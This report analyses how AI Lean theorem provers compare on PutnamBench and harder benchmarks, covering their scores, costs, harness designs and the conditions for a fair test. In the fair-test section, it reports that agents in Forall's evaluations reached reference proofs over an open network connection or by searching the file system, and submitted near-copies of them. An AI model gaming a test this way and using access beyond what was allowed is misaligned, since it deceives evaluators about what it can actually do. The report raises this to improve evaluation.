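Such a comparison should also account for versions. The h1 experiments used a February 2026 copy of FATE-X with Lean 4.28.0, whereas Seed-Prover 1.5 ran on Lean 4.22.0 in 2025. A newer Mathlib may contain lemmas that an earlier prover had to prove, and corrected statements can change a score, as on PutnamBench. Mistral does not say which versions it used. On FATE-X, a change affecting just two problems could put Seed-Prover ahead of Leanstral.

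## Rival provers on PutnamBench: matching the conditions and the costs

Mistral AI compared Leanstral 1.5's 587 solved problems on PutnamBench with the results of Seed-Prover 1.5, Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase. It acknowledged that some provers, including Aleph Prover, rank higher, but argued that they work under different conditions or cost far more. The tests behind the scores differed in the number of attempts and the amount of computation, and Seed-Prover's used a smaller set of problems. When these differences are corrected for as far as the published figures allow, Leanstral is still much cheaper than Seed-Prover but may not solve more problems. With help from informal proofs, Goedel-Architect had already solved more problems than Leanstral at a lower reported cost.

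### How the rival provers build a proof

AxProverBase has the simplest design, a loop in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes a proof and revises it after reading Lean's errors. Before writing each version, the model can make one round of searches in Mathlib or on the web. Once a proof compiles without placeholders or new axioms, a second model checks that the theorem statement has not changed and looks for tricks that the automatic checks miss. After each failure, the prover updates a short set of notes so it does not have to reread every earlier attempt.

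Requena and colleagues added these features one at a time on a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems. Lean's feedback helped most, followed by memory and then search. The program proved 7% more theorems when it kept notes than when it kept a record of its last five attempts, and it cost 20% less to run. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models in the same program. AxProverBase's score therefore largely reflects the ability of Opus 4.5, with modest help from the program.

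Goedel-Architect plans the whole proof before it proves any part. It calls the plan a blueprint, which is a graph of definitions and lemmas leading up to the target theorem. A run goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes the blueprint as a Lean file. It states every lemma formally, leaves the proofs blank and lists the earlier results that each lemma may use.
2. Separate prover runs work on the lemmas in parallel, with access to the Lean compiler and a Mathlib search tool. Each run sees only its own lemma and the results listed for it.
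3. If a run fails, it returns a diagnosis. It may propose splitting a hard lemma into easier ones, or report that the lemma is false, ideally with a proof of the opposite.
4. The model revises the blueprint, keeps the lemmas already proved, and starts another round.

A problem from the 1971 Putnam shows why the third step is useful. The task is to prove that c is a nonnegative integer if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n. The blueprint included a lemma stating that every nondecreasing function satisfying f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power of n. The prover disproved this with the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which excludes that function. Chung and colleagues found false lemmas in the blueprints for 292 of the 672 problems.

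They ran the system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. The system solved 200 problems from the first blueprints, and up to 16 rounds of revision raised the total to 508. They count all of this as one attempt because each problem gets only one initial blueprint.

Much of Goedel-Architect's score comes from its planning. On a random sample of 200 problems, it solved 76% in one attempt with eight rounds of revision. Its underlying model, working as a single agent with Lean and a search tool, solved 54.5% in 32 attempts.

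Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, also divides a theorem into lemmas, but it starts from an informal proof, which one model writes in ordinary mathematical language. A second model turns that proof into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas, and a third tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If a lemma is too hard, the system writes an informal proof of it and divides it again. If a lemma is false, the second model revises the outline. The paper *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives an initial limit of four levels of division. If the search reaches it without a proof, it restarts with the lemmas it has proved, which extends the limit to eight. The longest successful searches took about 53 hours.

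Much less is known about Aleph Prover, a closed system from Logical Intelligence. Requena and colleagues noted that no public paper described its design in detail. Logical Intelligence says that it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of code and that the prover receives the original English problem as well as the Lean statement. Its PutnamBench proofs average 18 lemmas and 924 lines of code, and took an average of 2,538 calls to Lean each.

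### The published scores and costs

The table lists these systems' results. The last column shows total spending divided by the number of problems solved, where the published figures allow it. An H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for one day.

| Prover | Solved | Attempts | Guidance | Weights | Reported cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | 8 | None mentioned | Open | About $4 per problem, token price not given | About $4.58 |
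| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | One search, 10 H20-days | Its own informal proofs | Closed | $300 or more per problem, Mistral's estimate | About $341 or more |
| Goedel-Architect | 508 of 672 | 1 | None | Open | $0.44 per problem, including failures | $0.58 |
| Goedel-Architect, guided | 597 of 672 | 4 | Informal proofs from language models | Open | $1.47 per problem, including failures | $1.65 |
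| AxProverBase | 365 of 672 | 1 | None, but web search allowed | Closed | $12.60 per problem, average of five test sets | About $23 |
| Aleph, December 2025 | 637 of 672 | Up to 2 runs | English problem statement | Closed | $54 per solved problem, excluding unsolved ones | More than $54 |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 of 672 | Up to 3 runs | English problem statement | Closed | $68 per solved problem, excluding unsolved ones | More than $68 |
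| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | Up to 4 runs | English problem statement | Closed | $74 per solved problem | $74 |

AxProverBase has two reported scores. Requena and colleagues report 54.7%, which matches 361 of 660 problems but no whole number out of 672. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists 54.3%, or 365 of 672. Both figures would be correct if AxProverBase later solved four of the 12 problems added to the benchmark.

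AxProverBase's cost on PutnamBench is also uncertain, because the $12.60 is an average over PutnamBench, the three FATE algebra tests and LeanCat, a set of problems in category theory. AxProverBase solved 98% of FATE-M, the easiest of these, and easy problems need fewer revisions, so its average cost on PutnamBench alone was probably higher.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. AxProverBase used an average of 4.2 million tokens per PutnamBench problem in its single attempt, close to the 4-million-token limit for each of Leanstral's eight attempts. The natural comparison would be Leanstral's score for a single attempt at that limit, but Mistral has not published it.

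Leanstral appears to use tokens more efficiently than Goedel-Architect. With eight attempts of up to 1 million tokens each, it solved 73% of the benchmark, while Goedel-Architect needed about 7 million tokens per problem to solve half of its 200-problem sample. Leanstral also uses half as many active parameters per token. However, Chung and colleagues' token count for Goedel-Architect includes all the text the model reads and writes, and Leanstral's budget may not include all of that.

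### The seven-problem lead over Seed-Prover 1.5

Leanstral's seven-problem lead over ByteDance's prover depends on the problem set, because Leanstral was tested on 12 more problems. ByteDance confirms in its paper that its score of 580 is out of 660 problems, from the competitions of 1962 to 2024. Logical Intelligence explains in its December 2025 report that the other 12 come from the 2025 Putnam Competition.

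ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on those 12 problems separately and solved 11, all except A5. Adding those 11 to the 580 gives 591 out of 672 (87.9%), four more than Leanstral.

This total slightly favors Seed-Prover, which had up to 40 H20-days for each of the 2025 problems but only 10 for each of the others. The solution times listed in the paper allow a rough correction. If the search used computation at a steady rate and would have reached the 40-day limit after nine hours, when it found the last solution, it would have used 10 H20-days after 2.25 hours. By then it had solved five of the 2025 problems, which would make its total 585, two fewer than Leanstral's.

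If the same budget would have lasted 16 hours, Seed-Prover would have used 10 H20-days after four hours. It had solved nine problems by then, which brought its total to 589, two more than Leanstral's. The published times don't show which prover would solve more problems with 10 H20-days for each one.

The other approach is to leave the 12 problems from 2025 out of Leanstral's score, but Mistral has not listed the problems Leanstral solved. If Leanstral solved seven of the 12, as Goedel-Architect did without guidance, it ties with Seed-Prover at 580. If it solved 10 or 11, in line with its success rate on the whole benchmark, it scores 577 or 576 on the original 660 problems, and Seed-Prover is ahead.

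The PutnamBench leaderboard may understate Seed-Prover 1.5's score. In January 2026 the leaderboard, as reproduced by Requena and colleagues, listed Seed-Prover with 581 solved problems out of 672. ByteDance's paper reports 580 in its main test, and adding the results of its separate test on the 2025 problems would bring the total to 591. The leaderboard therefore seems to count most of the 2025 problems as unsolved. Ganguly and colleagues accordingly give Seed-Prover's score as 86.5%, about a percentage point below Leanstral's, although Seed-Prover solved 87.9% of the problems in ByteDance's main test.

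Corrections to the benchmark may matter even more. Aleph's work had led to repairs of 15 faulty statements by late December 2025, 27 by early January and 28 by August. ByteDance probably tested Seed-Prover before most of these repairs, while Mistral may have used the corrected statements. The net effect could easily exceed seven problems in either direction.

Even without these complications, the published results would be best read as a tie, since the seven-problem lead is smaller than the standard error of Leanstral's score alone, which is about 8.6 problems.

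### Which provers count as guided

Mistral AI included Goedel-Architect in its comparison only "without natural-language guidance". In the guided version, the blueprint follows an informal proof written in advance. Chung and colleagues used this version for harder problems, with a separate set of DeepSeek models to write and correct the informal proofs. With four attempts, the guided version solved 597 problems, ten more than Leanstral solved with eight. It cost $985.67 in total, or $1.47 per problem, a little over a third of Mistral's figure for Leanstral.

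Chung and colleagues published this result in June 2026, before Leanstral 1.5 came out. Mistral accounts for it in its announcement by noting that some higher-ranked provers receive informal proofs. But The Decoder published Mistral's chart with a caption saying that only the closed Aleph Prover beats Leanstral on PutnamBench, which is true only if one excludes guided results.

It makes sense to separate guided and unguided results because an informal proof supplies the overall strategy, which is often the hardest part to find from the Lean statement alone. Chung and colleagues examined nine competition problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve without guidance in four to 12 runs each. With an informal proof from Gemini 3.1 Pro and a similar number of runs, it solved all nine.

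But Seed-Prover 1.5 also begins with an informal proof from a language model, and Mistral did include that system. The main difference is that ByteDance presents its informal prover as part of the system, while Chung and colleagues present theirs as an optional addition. A comparison of complete systems should include both, as long as models write the informal proofs and the cost covers that work, but a comparison of single models using tools should leave both out. AxProverBase would then be the best match for Leanstral in the table.

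Whether guided Goedel-Architect counts as fully open is less clear. Ganguly and colleagues label it a mixture of open and closed models because of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closed. According to Chung and colleagues, open DeepSeek models wrote the informal proofs for the main PutnamBench test, and Gemini helped in other tests. In one of those, Goedel-Architect solved four Putnam 2025 problems with Gemini's help. The Putnam 2025 problems are also part of PutnamBench, and it is unclear whether the 597 includes any Gemini-assisted solutions.

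Leanstral solved 79 more problems than the unguided version and cost about nine times as much per problem. If both cost figures are accurate, the extra cost was about $30 per additional solution. A user who has already tried Goedel-Architect could run Leanstral only on the problems left unsolved, but estimating how many more it would solve requires both provers' lists of solved problems.

### Mistral's estimates of $4 and $300

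Mistral AI puts the cost of Leanstral at about $4 per problem, and of Seed-Prover 1.5 at $300 or more. The second figure is Mistral's own estimate, based on Seed-Prover's budget of 10 H20-days per problem. Ten days is 240 hours, so $300 implies a price of

$300 / 240 = $1.25 per GPU-hour

Mistral does not give the hourly price it used. At $2 per hour, the same budget would cost $480.

The bigger uncertainty is how much of its compute budget Seed-Prover used. ByteDance lists a budget of 10 H20-days per problem and reports that most of the solved problems took only the first few hours of search, but it gives no average for actual use. If Seed-Prover used a tenth of the budget on average, each problem would cost about $30 at Mistral's implied price. That is roughly seven times as much as Leanstral, compared with 75 times if it used the full budget. The costs would be equal only if Seed-Prover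 averaged 3.2 GPU-hours per problem. It is therefore safe to say that Leanstral is much cheaper, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

The $4 figure is harder to check because Mistral's announcement gives no token price. Mistral lists Leanstral 1.5 as free, so the estimate must be based on some other price. The closest substitute is the price of Mistral Small 4, the general-purpose model that Jana and colleagues identify as Leanstral 1.5's starting point. The cloud-cost company CloudZero lists that model at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

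At those prices, Leanstral's full budget of 32 million tokens per problem would cost $4.80 if it were all input and $19.20 if it were all output. The average cost should be lower, since successful attempts stop early.

Mistral's scores at smaller budgets allow a closer estimate. Leanstral would have used the full 32 million tokens on each of the 85 problems it didn't solve. On each of the 94 problems it solved only after the limit rose above 1 million tokens, it would have used at least 1 million in each of eight attempts, or 8 million per problem. Applying the same reasoning to the easier problems gives a minimum of about 3.95 billion tokens for the whole benchmark, or 5.9 million per problem. If these were all output tokens, they would cost $3.53 per problem at Mistral Small 4's price.

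That is close enough to $4 that Mistral could plausibly have based its estimate on Mistral Small 4's price, but it doesn't prove that Mistral did. The calculation assumes that Leanstral made all eight attempts at every problem, never stopped early, and had a budget that counted only its output. It also leaves less than 50 cents per problem for input. An agent normally sends its earlier text back to the model with every request, so its input can be many times larger than its output. Mistral may have heavily discounted repeated text or left it out of the estimate.

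If the $4 is an average over all 672 problems, the full test cost about $2,690, or $4.58 for each of the 587 problems solved. Since Mistral rounded the $4, the cost per solved problem could be from about $4.00 to $5.15.

Seed-Prover's estimate is also the cost of renting chips, while Leanstral's is presumably a per-token price, which depends on how efficiently a provider serves many users at once. A direct comparison would require Mistral to publish how many GPU-hours Leanstral used. Ganguly and colleagues repeat Mistral's $300 figure in their table, so the table does not independently confirm it.

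### How accounting changes the cost of a proof

Chung and colleagues spent $294 on Goedel-Architect's unguided run of 672 problems, or $0.44 per problem. They also report an average of $0.21 for each problem the system solved and $1.14 for each one it failed to solve. Dividing the total by the 508 successes gives $0.58 per successful proof. This is a better measure of what a proof costs than $0.21, which leaves out spending on failures even though nobody knows in advance which problems will fail.

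Aleph's earlier costs leave out the same kind of spending. The reported averages include earlier failed runs on a problem only if Aleph eventually solved it. Logical Intelligence first ran Aleph with a limit of $100 per problem and solved 500. It then retried most of the remaining problems with a limit of $300, which brought the total to 637. A third run with a limit of $1,000 raised the total to 668, and a last run with $500 more per problem solved the final four.

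The effect is largest for the first run. Subtracting the cost of the 137 later solutions from the total for all 637 leaves about $11,700 for the first 500, or $23 each. If Aleph also spent its full $100 on each of the 160 problems it failed to solve, the total would be about $27,700, or $55 per solved problem. Leanstral solved 87 more problems than this run, at about $4.58 per solved problem. This strongly supports Mistral's point about cost, because Aleph overtook Leanstral's score only when Logical Intelligence allowed it to spend much more.

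By August 2026 Aleph had solved all 672 problems, so its total of $49,713.80, or $73.98 per problem, left out no unsolved ones. In January, Logical Intelligence had reported $45,377.66 for 668 solutions. The difference suggests the last four problems cost about $1,084 each, more than 200 times Leanstral's average cost per solved problem. The August total still omits some spending, because Logical Intelligence did not count its attempts on a faulty problem statement before the statement was fixed.

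Logical Intelligence described the 637 and 668 solutions as the result of a single attempt per problem. Each problem did get only one launch per run, but difficult problems were included in several runs, so calling Aleph's final score pass@1 would be misleading. It is better described as the result of up to four runs with an increasing budget. This is a sensible way to use a prover, since most problems never need the expensive runs.

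Token prices can also change after a test. Ganguly and colleagues report that one DeepSeek-based system solved PutnamBench for $0.17 per problem at DeepSeek's earlier prices, but that the same run would cost $0.49 at the off-peak prices of November 2026. Goedel-Architect's $0.44 may also be out of date. Readers could recalculate the cost at any price if developers published separate token counts for new input, repeated input and output. Mistral has not published such counts for Leanstral.

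### Mistral Prover and the November leaderboard

Leanstral's position on the PutnamBench leaderboard had changed considerably by 13 November 2026, when Ganguly and colleagues checked it. A later Goedel-Architect run, using both open and closed models, had solved 642 problems (95.5%) at a reported cost of $5.80. Several other systems had solved every problem. Ganguly and colleagues' own service, EUREKA, solved 670 with an open-weight model for $0.17 per problem.

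Mistral Prover, an open-weights entry on the leaderboard, scored 97.9%. That is 658 problems, 71 more than Leanstral 1.5 solved in July. Ganguly and colleagues note that it received informal reference proofs, but they don't give its cost or number of attempts.

Reference proofs may help a prover much more than the guidance Goedel-Architect received. Chung and colleagues had language models write the informal proofs for PutnamBench, so those proofs could be wrong, and finding a valid argument was part of the task. A reference proof is normally a known, correct solution. Mistral Prover's score may therefore mostly measure how well it turns an existing argument into Lean, while Leanstral apparently had to find the argument itself.

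No published source appears to explain how Mistral Prover relates to Leanstral. Ganguly and colleagues list the two separately without describing a connection. Mistral's July announcement does not mention Mistral Prover, and Mistral AI's card for Leanstral 1.5 does not name Mistral Prover as a replacement. Mistral Prover could be Leanstral 1.5 with reference proofs added, a later Leanstral under a different name, or a new model.

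If Mistral Prover is Leanstral 1.5, the 71 extra problems roughly measure how much reference proofs help it. If it is a new model, the increase combines the effects of new training and the reference proofs, and only a test without those proofs could separate them.

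## General-purpose models run as Lean provers

By November 2026 several groups had solved nearly all of PutnamBench with general-purpose models. These models were trained on some Lean code, but their developers did not build them as provers. The groups that ran them relied on the harness instead of adding Lean training. Their scores suggest that specialised training no longer gives an advantage in the number of competition problems solved, but this is unproven because nobody appears to have run Leanstral in the same harnesses.

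### How three of the harnesses work

Eureka, EasyProver and Maestro all let a model edit a Lean file, read Lean's errors and search Mathlib, much as Vibe does for Leanstral. They differ mainly in how they handle a long or failing proof.

Eureka is a public proving service that Ganguly and colleagues run on a supercomputer in Texas. One lead agent works on each theorem. It can send Lean up to 32 candidate steps in one call, and Lean tests them against a copy of the file in memory, without reloading Mathlib. The lead can also start up to eight helpers, each with its own conversation, and merge useful parts of their work. When a run fails, Eureka starts a new conversation and gives the new lead the partly finished file, the earlier lead's notes and any report from the checker.

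In the published records, helpers took part in only 8% of the solved entries across eight benchmarks, and agents used the special search tools in 11% of runs. In runs with a single agent, the model's text generation took 86% of the time and Lean's checks took 9%. On mathematics, 59% of the reasoning came in the first third of a run. Ganguly and colleagues interpret this as the model planning in a few long turns and then testing small variations in Lean.

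*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An agent can start child agents, which can start their own. Each child starts with an empty conversation and a private copy of the project. It may make dozens of tool calls while working on a lemma but return only the lemma, so failed attempts don't fill the parent's context. EasyProver tests tactics in the same way. In one example, the tests produced about 30,000 tokens of output, and the agent received only the 30-token tactic that worked. The hardest proofs used more than 300 child agents in a single run.

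*Maestro* adds a coordinator, an agent that follows the whole proof. A prover that fails has to report what it tried, which facts it lacked and any counterexample it suspects. The coordinator can then retry the lemma with a hint, add a fact that several branches need, try to disprove the statement, or abandon a branch. On one algebra problem, the coordinator traced two failing lemmas to a poor choice of curve at the start of the proof. It discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, and finished the proof 1.4 hours later with a simpler curve. A version without the coordinator kept returning to its own wrong construction until it gave up.

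### Near-complete scores on PutnamBench

The table compares these systems with Leanstral 1.5 and two others that report complete scores. NEAR AI's agent uses shell commands and retries after failures. Forall has a second agent review each finished proof without seeing the first agent's work.

| System | Model | Solved, of 672 | Cost per problem | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 670 | $0.17 | Restarts, no time limit |
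| EasyProver | Claude Fable 5 | 669 | – | One run |
| Maestro | Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 669 | – | One run, no web access |
| NEAR AI | DeepSeek V4 (open weights) | 672 | $0.17, or $0.49 at November prices | Retries, two repaired statements |
| Forall | Claude Opus 5 | 672 | $4.72, including review | Answers supplied |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Leanstral 1.5 (open weights) | 587 | About $4 | Eight attempts |

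Differences of two or three problems between the top systems mean little, because the systems worked from different versions of the benchmark. Maestro disproved two of its 672 statements. One, from 1974, describes a regular pentagon so loosely that a triangle with two doubled corners also fits. The other, from 2017, is meant to state that f(1/2) is irrational, but it is written in Lean as `f 1/2`, which means f(1) divided by 2. The series for f(1) diverges, and Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so the expression equals 0, which is rational.

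Nobody could validly prove more than 670 problems on that version. The two problems Eureka failed on, 1979 B5 and 2021 A6, are not the two whose statements Maestro disproved, so Eureka must have proved differently worded versions of those statements. NEAR AI may have repaired the same two.

Eureka solved 83 more problems than Leanstral 1.5 at about a twenty-fourth of the reported cost. More surprisingly, Forall's cost is close to Leanstral's even though Forall uses an expensive closed model. According to the paper on Forall, its proofs cost an average of $3.52 per problem and the reviews another $1.20. Leanstral's eight attempts cost about $4 per problem and left 85 problems unsolved. Leanstral was much cheaper than Opus 4.6 on FLTEval, but it has no clear price advantage over a frontier model on PutnamBench. A single Leanstral attempt would be cheaper, but Mistral has not published a score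 for one.

### Newer models and better harnesses

Maestro's developers ran each of four models twice, once in Maestro and once in an ordinary coding agent with Lean tools (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's). This separates the effects of the model and the harness better than any of the other studies. The table shows how many statements each setup proved on PutnamBench and on arXivLean, a set of 89 theorems from recent research papers.

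| Model | PutnamBench, coding agent | PutnamBench, Maestro | arXivLean, coding agent | arXivLean, Maestro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 587 | 663 | 22 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 667 | 669 | 33 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 661 | 668 | 37 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 661 | 669 | 40 | 57 |

As an ordinary coding agent, Opus 4.8 solved 587 PutnamBench problems in one run, the same number that Leanstral 1.5 solved in eight attempts. Switching to Opus 5 added 80 problems, while moving Opus 4.8 to Maestro instead added 76. With Opus 5, Maestro added only two, because almost no problems were left to solve.

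Either a newer model or a better harness around an older one is therefore enough to explain a gap of 80 problems on PutnamBench. On the harder arXivLean theorems, the harness still added 17 to 26 proofs for each model. It also reduced the amount of reasoning a model needed. At its low-effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved zero to two of the six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Codex, and three to five in Maestro.

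EasyProver's developers did not test Fable 5 without their harness. The same model solved 661 problems in Claude Code, so the harness's recursive agents probably added fewer than ten more.

### Restarts, time and cached tokens

Eureka's result is the most relevant to Leanstral, because its model also has open weights and costs little. Eureka's first attempts solved 576 PutnamBench problems (85.7%), 11 fewer than Leanstral solved in eight attempts. Restarts solved another 94. A restart begins with a partial proof and notes on what failed, so it is not a fresh attempt in the pass@k sense. Leanstral's eight attempts presumably each started from scratch.

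Ganguly and colleagues let even a first attempt in Eureka run for up to 10,000 turns, with no time limit. Eureka solved only a quarter of PutnamBench within 30 minutes per problem. The median solution took 59 minutes, and the slowest 1% took more than nine hours. The agent could also assume that each statement was provable, so it did not have to search for counterexamples.

The low cost depends partly on cached tokens. When an agent sends earlier text back to the model, a provider that has stored the computation for that text can charge less to process it. DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens are $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Cached input made up 97% of the tokens in Eureka's solved entries but only 20% of the cost.

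Ganguly and colleagues calculate that Eureka's PutnamBench run would have cost $0.45 per problem if cached text had cost ten times as much. By the same arithmetic, it would have cost about $1.70 with no discount for cached text, less than half of Leanstral's $4. If Mistral left repeated text out of its estimate, the comparable cost for Eureka is about $0.14. Leanstral therefore cost between 2 and 30 times as much per problem as Eureka, depending on how Mistral counted.

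DeepSeek's prices for new input and output are the same as those listed for Mistral Small 4, the model behind Leanstral. If Mistral based its estimate on those prices, the rest of the gap must come from the number of tokens. Eureka's data support this. With a limit of ten cents per problem, it solved 64% of PutnamBench, or about 430 problems. At its average mix of tokens across all eight benchmarks, ten cents pays for roughly 210,000 tokens of new text. Leanstral solved 44 problems with eight attempts of 50,000 tokens each, and 244 with eight attempts of 200,000. One attempt of 400,000 tokens might have solved more than eight of 50,000, but probably not enough to reach 430.

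Ganguly and colleagues used a model that DeepSeek described in a September 2026 paper, more than two months after Leanstral 1.5 appeared. A newer model may have been trained on more published solutions to Putnam problems. Memorisation is unlikely to fully explain Eureka's Putnam results, though, because Eureka also proved 111 of the 114 theorems that rely only on Mathlib or shared definitions in StochBench, a set of theorems about random processes that first appeared in 2026.

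### What a fair test would hold fixed

The papers on Eureka, EasyProver, Maestro and Forall report no runs with Leanstral. The *Magenta* study comes closest to a matched comparison, but its 30 competition problems were too easy to show whether Leanstral or Codex could solve more.

A better test would run Leanstral 1.5, Mistral Small 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in both Vibe and Eureka. The difference between the two Mistral models would show how much the Lean training helps. The difference between the harnesses would show how much of Eureka's score a user could get by changing only the harness. Ganguly and colleagues argue that such crossed comparisons are necessary because the effect of one component depends on the model and budget used with it.

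All six runs would need the same conditions:

- the same copy of PutnamBench and the same version of Mathlib, with the answers either supplied to every model or withheld from all of them
- the same limit on spending or new tokens per problem, covering all restarts and helpers
- the same final checker
- no access to the internet or to other copies of the benchmark on the machine.

The last condition matters because, during earlier evaluations, Forall's developer found agents that had accessed the reference proofs through an open network connection or by searching the file system. Some of their submissions were almost identical to the reference text. The developer also found 229 recorded failures that came from login errors, where the agent had not attempted a proof. Evaluators should therefore read the logs as well as the scores.

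The experiment is feasible because Eureka's software and the weights of Leanstral and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are public. One obstacle is Leanstral's context window, which holds 256,000 tokens. On long mathematics runs, the conversation of Eureka's lead agent grew to about 440,000 tokens by turn 115. Eureka needed compaction in only 11 runs, but it would need compaction regularly with Leanstral. Mistral trained Leanstral to work with compaction, so the fairest comparison would give both models the same budget and let each use its own context settings.

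### The case for a specialised model

Leanstral's strongest advantage is its size. It has half the active parameters and less than half the total parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predecessor of Eureka's model. A research group with unpublished proofs or a company with confidential code can keep its work on its own machines by running Leanstral on four GPUs. The downloaded version also never changes, so other people can repeat an experiment exactly. Closed models such as Opus 5 offer neither benefit.

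DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash offers both to anyone with enough hardware, so Leanstral's main advantage over it is its smaller size. Fewer active parameters save money only if the model doesn't need many more tokens to find a proof, and the PutnamBench figures suggest that Leanstral does need many more.

The best evidence that Lean training helps is still Mistral's FLTEval test from March, in which the first Leanstral beat much larger open general-purpose models that have since been replaced. Later evidence mostly favours general models, and not only on competition problems. Leanstral 1.5 solved 34 of 100 problems on FATE-X, which is no longer the record. The four ordinary coding agents in the Maestro study solved between 54 and 77, and Maestro proved up to 91.

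For users who can pay for a frontier model or run a larger open one, the published results favour the general-purpose model. Leanstral is a reasonable choice on limited hardware, although a recent general model of similar size might do as well in a good harness. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two either.

### Tests that still separate provers

PutnamBench can no longer rank the best systems, so harder tests are taking its place. On arXivLean, even Maestro proved at most 60 of the 89 theorems. One of these theorems bounds the size of a family of sets in which any three members share a minimum number of elements. None of the ordinary coding agents proved it, but Maestro did with each of two different models. The two proofs used different arguments, and neither resembled the published proof.

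StochBench separates systems for another reason, which is that most of its theorems concern objects Mathlib does not yet define. Each of these theorems therefore includes the properties it needs as assumptions. Eureka proved 243 of these 336 theorems (72%) and 97% of the others.

The Lean project's test, lean-eval, is a public collection of hard theorems with a leaderboard. Contributed problems should be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions and preferably have a known informal proof. The organiser usually left out any problem that Harmonic's prover Aristotle could solve with a single query. A solution counts only if the comparator accepts it, and code quality doesn't matter.

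The problems range from the finite Ramsey theorem for graphs, a standard undergraduate result, to the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. In an early copy of the leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 problems solved. By mid-October 2026, Lean listed Axiom Math's Axiom Prover with 264 and a team called Humanfia with 262.

Humanfia's results are further evidence that general-purpose models can work as Lean provers. Its entry is listed under GPT-5.6 Sol, but the team credits Claude Opus 5.5 and newer OpenAI models in its notes on two of its hardest proofs. One of these proofs spans 5,271 Lean files and took nearly three hours to check on a four-core machine.

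However, the leaderboard is a poor guide to the models themselves. Teams can spend as much as they like, and for one proof Humanfia's staff prepared notes on the route, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. Leanstral is not in the top two, and it is unclear whether anyone has submitted proofs written with it. Even a low position would be little evidence of weakness, since a team's score depends on how many problems it chooses to attempt.

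Vals AI's *ProofBench* is closer to a controlled comparison. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, each model works on the same 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. The model can search Mathlib and run code, and has up to 40 turns per problem. Because the problems are private, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

It is also unclear whether Vals AI has tested Leanstral. If it does test the model, the turn limit could greatly affect the score. Leanstral's successful attempts in the *Magenta* study took a median of about 300 internal calls, so it might run out of turns on problems it could otherwise solve. Judging the score fairly would require a second run with a higher limit.

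## Proving properties of programs and finding bugs

Lean can also check claims about software, for example that a function never crashes or that a sorting routine returns its items in order. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 primarily for mathematics but presents two case studies of its work on code, one a proof about the running time of a data structure and the other a search for bugs in Rust programs. The July announcement gives no score on a program-verification benchmark and reports no run of the March model on either case, so the case studies show what Leanstral 1.5 can do but not how much it improved.

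### From Rust code to a Lean theorem

Proving a property of a program in Lean requires a model of the code, a theorem stating that the model has the property, and a proof of that theorem. A program written in Lean is its own model, but one written in Rust, a language common in systems software, has to be translated first. Mistral used Aeneas, which turns safe Rust (code that stays within the compiler's memory checks) into Lean functions.

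Take a Rust function that adds one to an unsigned 64-bit integer:

```rust
pub fn next(x: u64) -> u64 { x + 1 }
```

The Lean version from Aeneas would look roughly like this:

```lean
def next (x : Std.U64) : Result Std.U64 := do
  x + 1#u64
```

The main change is the word `Result`. Adding one to the largest 64-bit integer overflows, so the Lean function returns either a number or a failure. Aeneas treats division by zero and reading past the end of an array in the same way. A property of this function could be

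```lean
theorem next_spec (x : Std.U64) (h : x.val < U64.max) :
    next x {| y => y.val = x.val + 1 |} := by sorry
```

with `sorry` where the proof should go. Here `x.val` is the ordinary number that the machine integer represents. The special brackets mean that the call finishes without failing and that its result y satisfies the condition inside. The assumption `h` is a precondition, which rules out the largest integer. Without it the theorem is false.

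Loops and changing variables take more work to translate because Lean functions cannot overwrite memory. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, the EasyProver paper, describes how Aeneas translates both. Aeneas turns a loop into one function that runs a single pass and another that repeats it. The first function returns either the values for the next pass or the final result. When Rust code changes one element of a list, Aeneas produces the old element and a function that builds the new list from the replacement. For the second element of [5, 7, 9], it produces 7 and a function that returns [5, 4, 9] when given 4. A proof then has to show that every new list still has the right length, because later reads might otherwise fail.

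The theorem is about the Lean model, so it might not hold for the Rust program if the translation contains an error. EasyProver's developers ran each Rust program and its Lean version on the same inputs and kept only the pairs whose outputs matched. Of the 2,356 programming problems they attempted, 2,045 (86.8%) passed this and every earlier stage. They also left out programs with hash tables, closures and some kinds of references, which their pipeline does not support. Mistral does not mention comparing outputs or say how much of each repository Aeneas could translate.

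A correct proof of a program also does not cover the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a fuzzing test of a verified version of the compression library zlib. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

### Counting steps in an AVL tree

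An AVL tree is a binary tree that keeps its items in sorted order. At every node, the heights of the two subtrees may differ by at most one, a rule that the course notes *CSCI C343 Data Structures Spring 2025* (2025) call the AVL invariant. Adding 1, 2 and 3 in that order to an ordinary search tree produces a chain with 1 at the top. An AVL tree rotates the chain so that 2 is at the top, with 1 and 3 below it. Because the tree stays shallow, finding where a new item belongs takes few steps.

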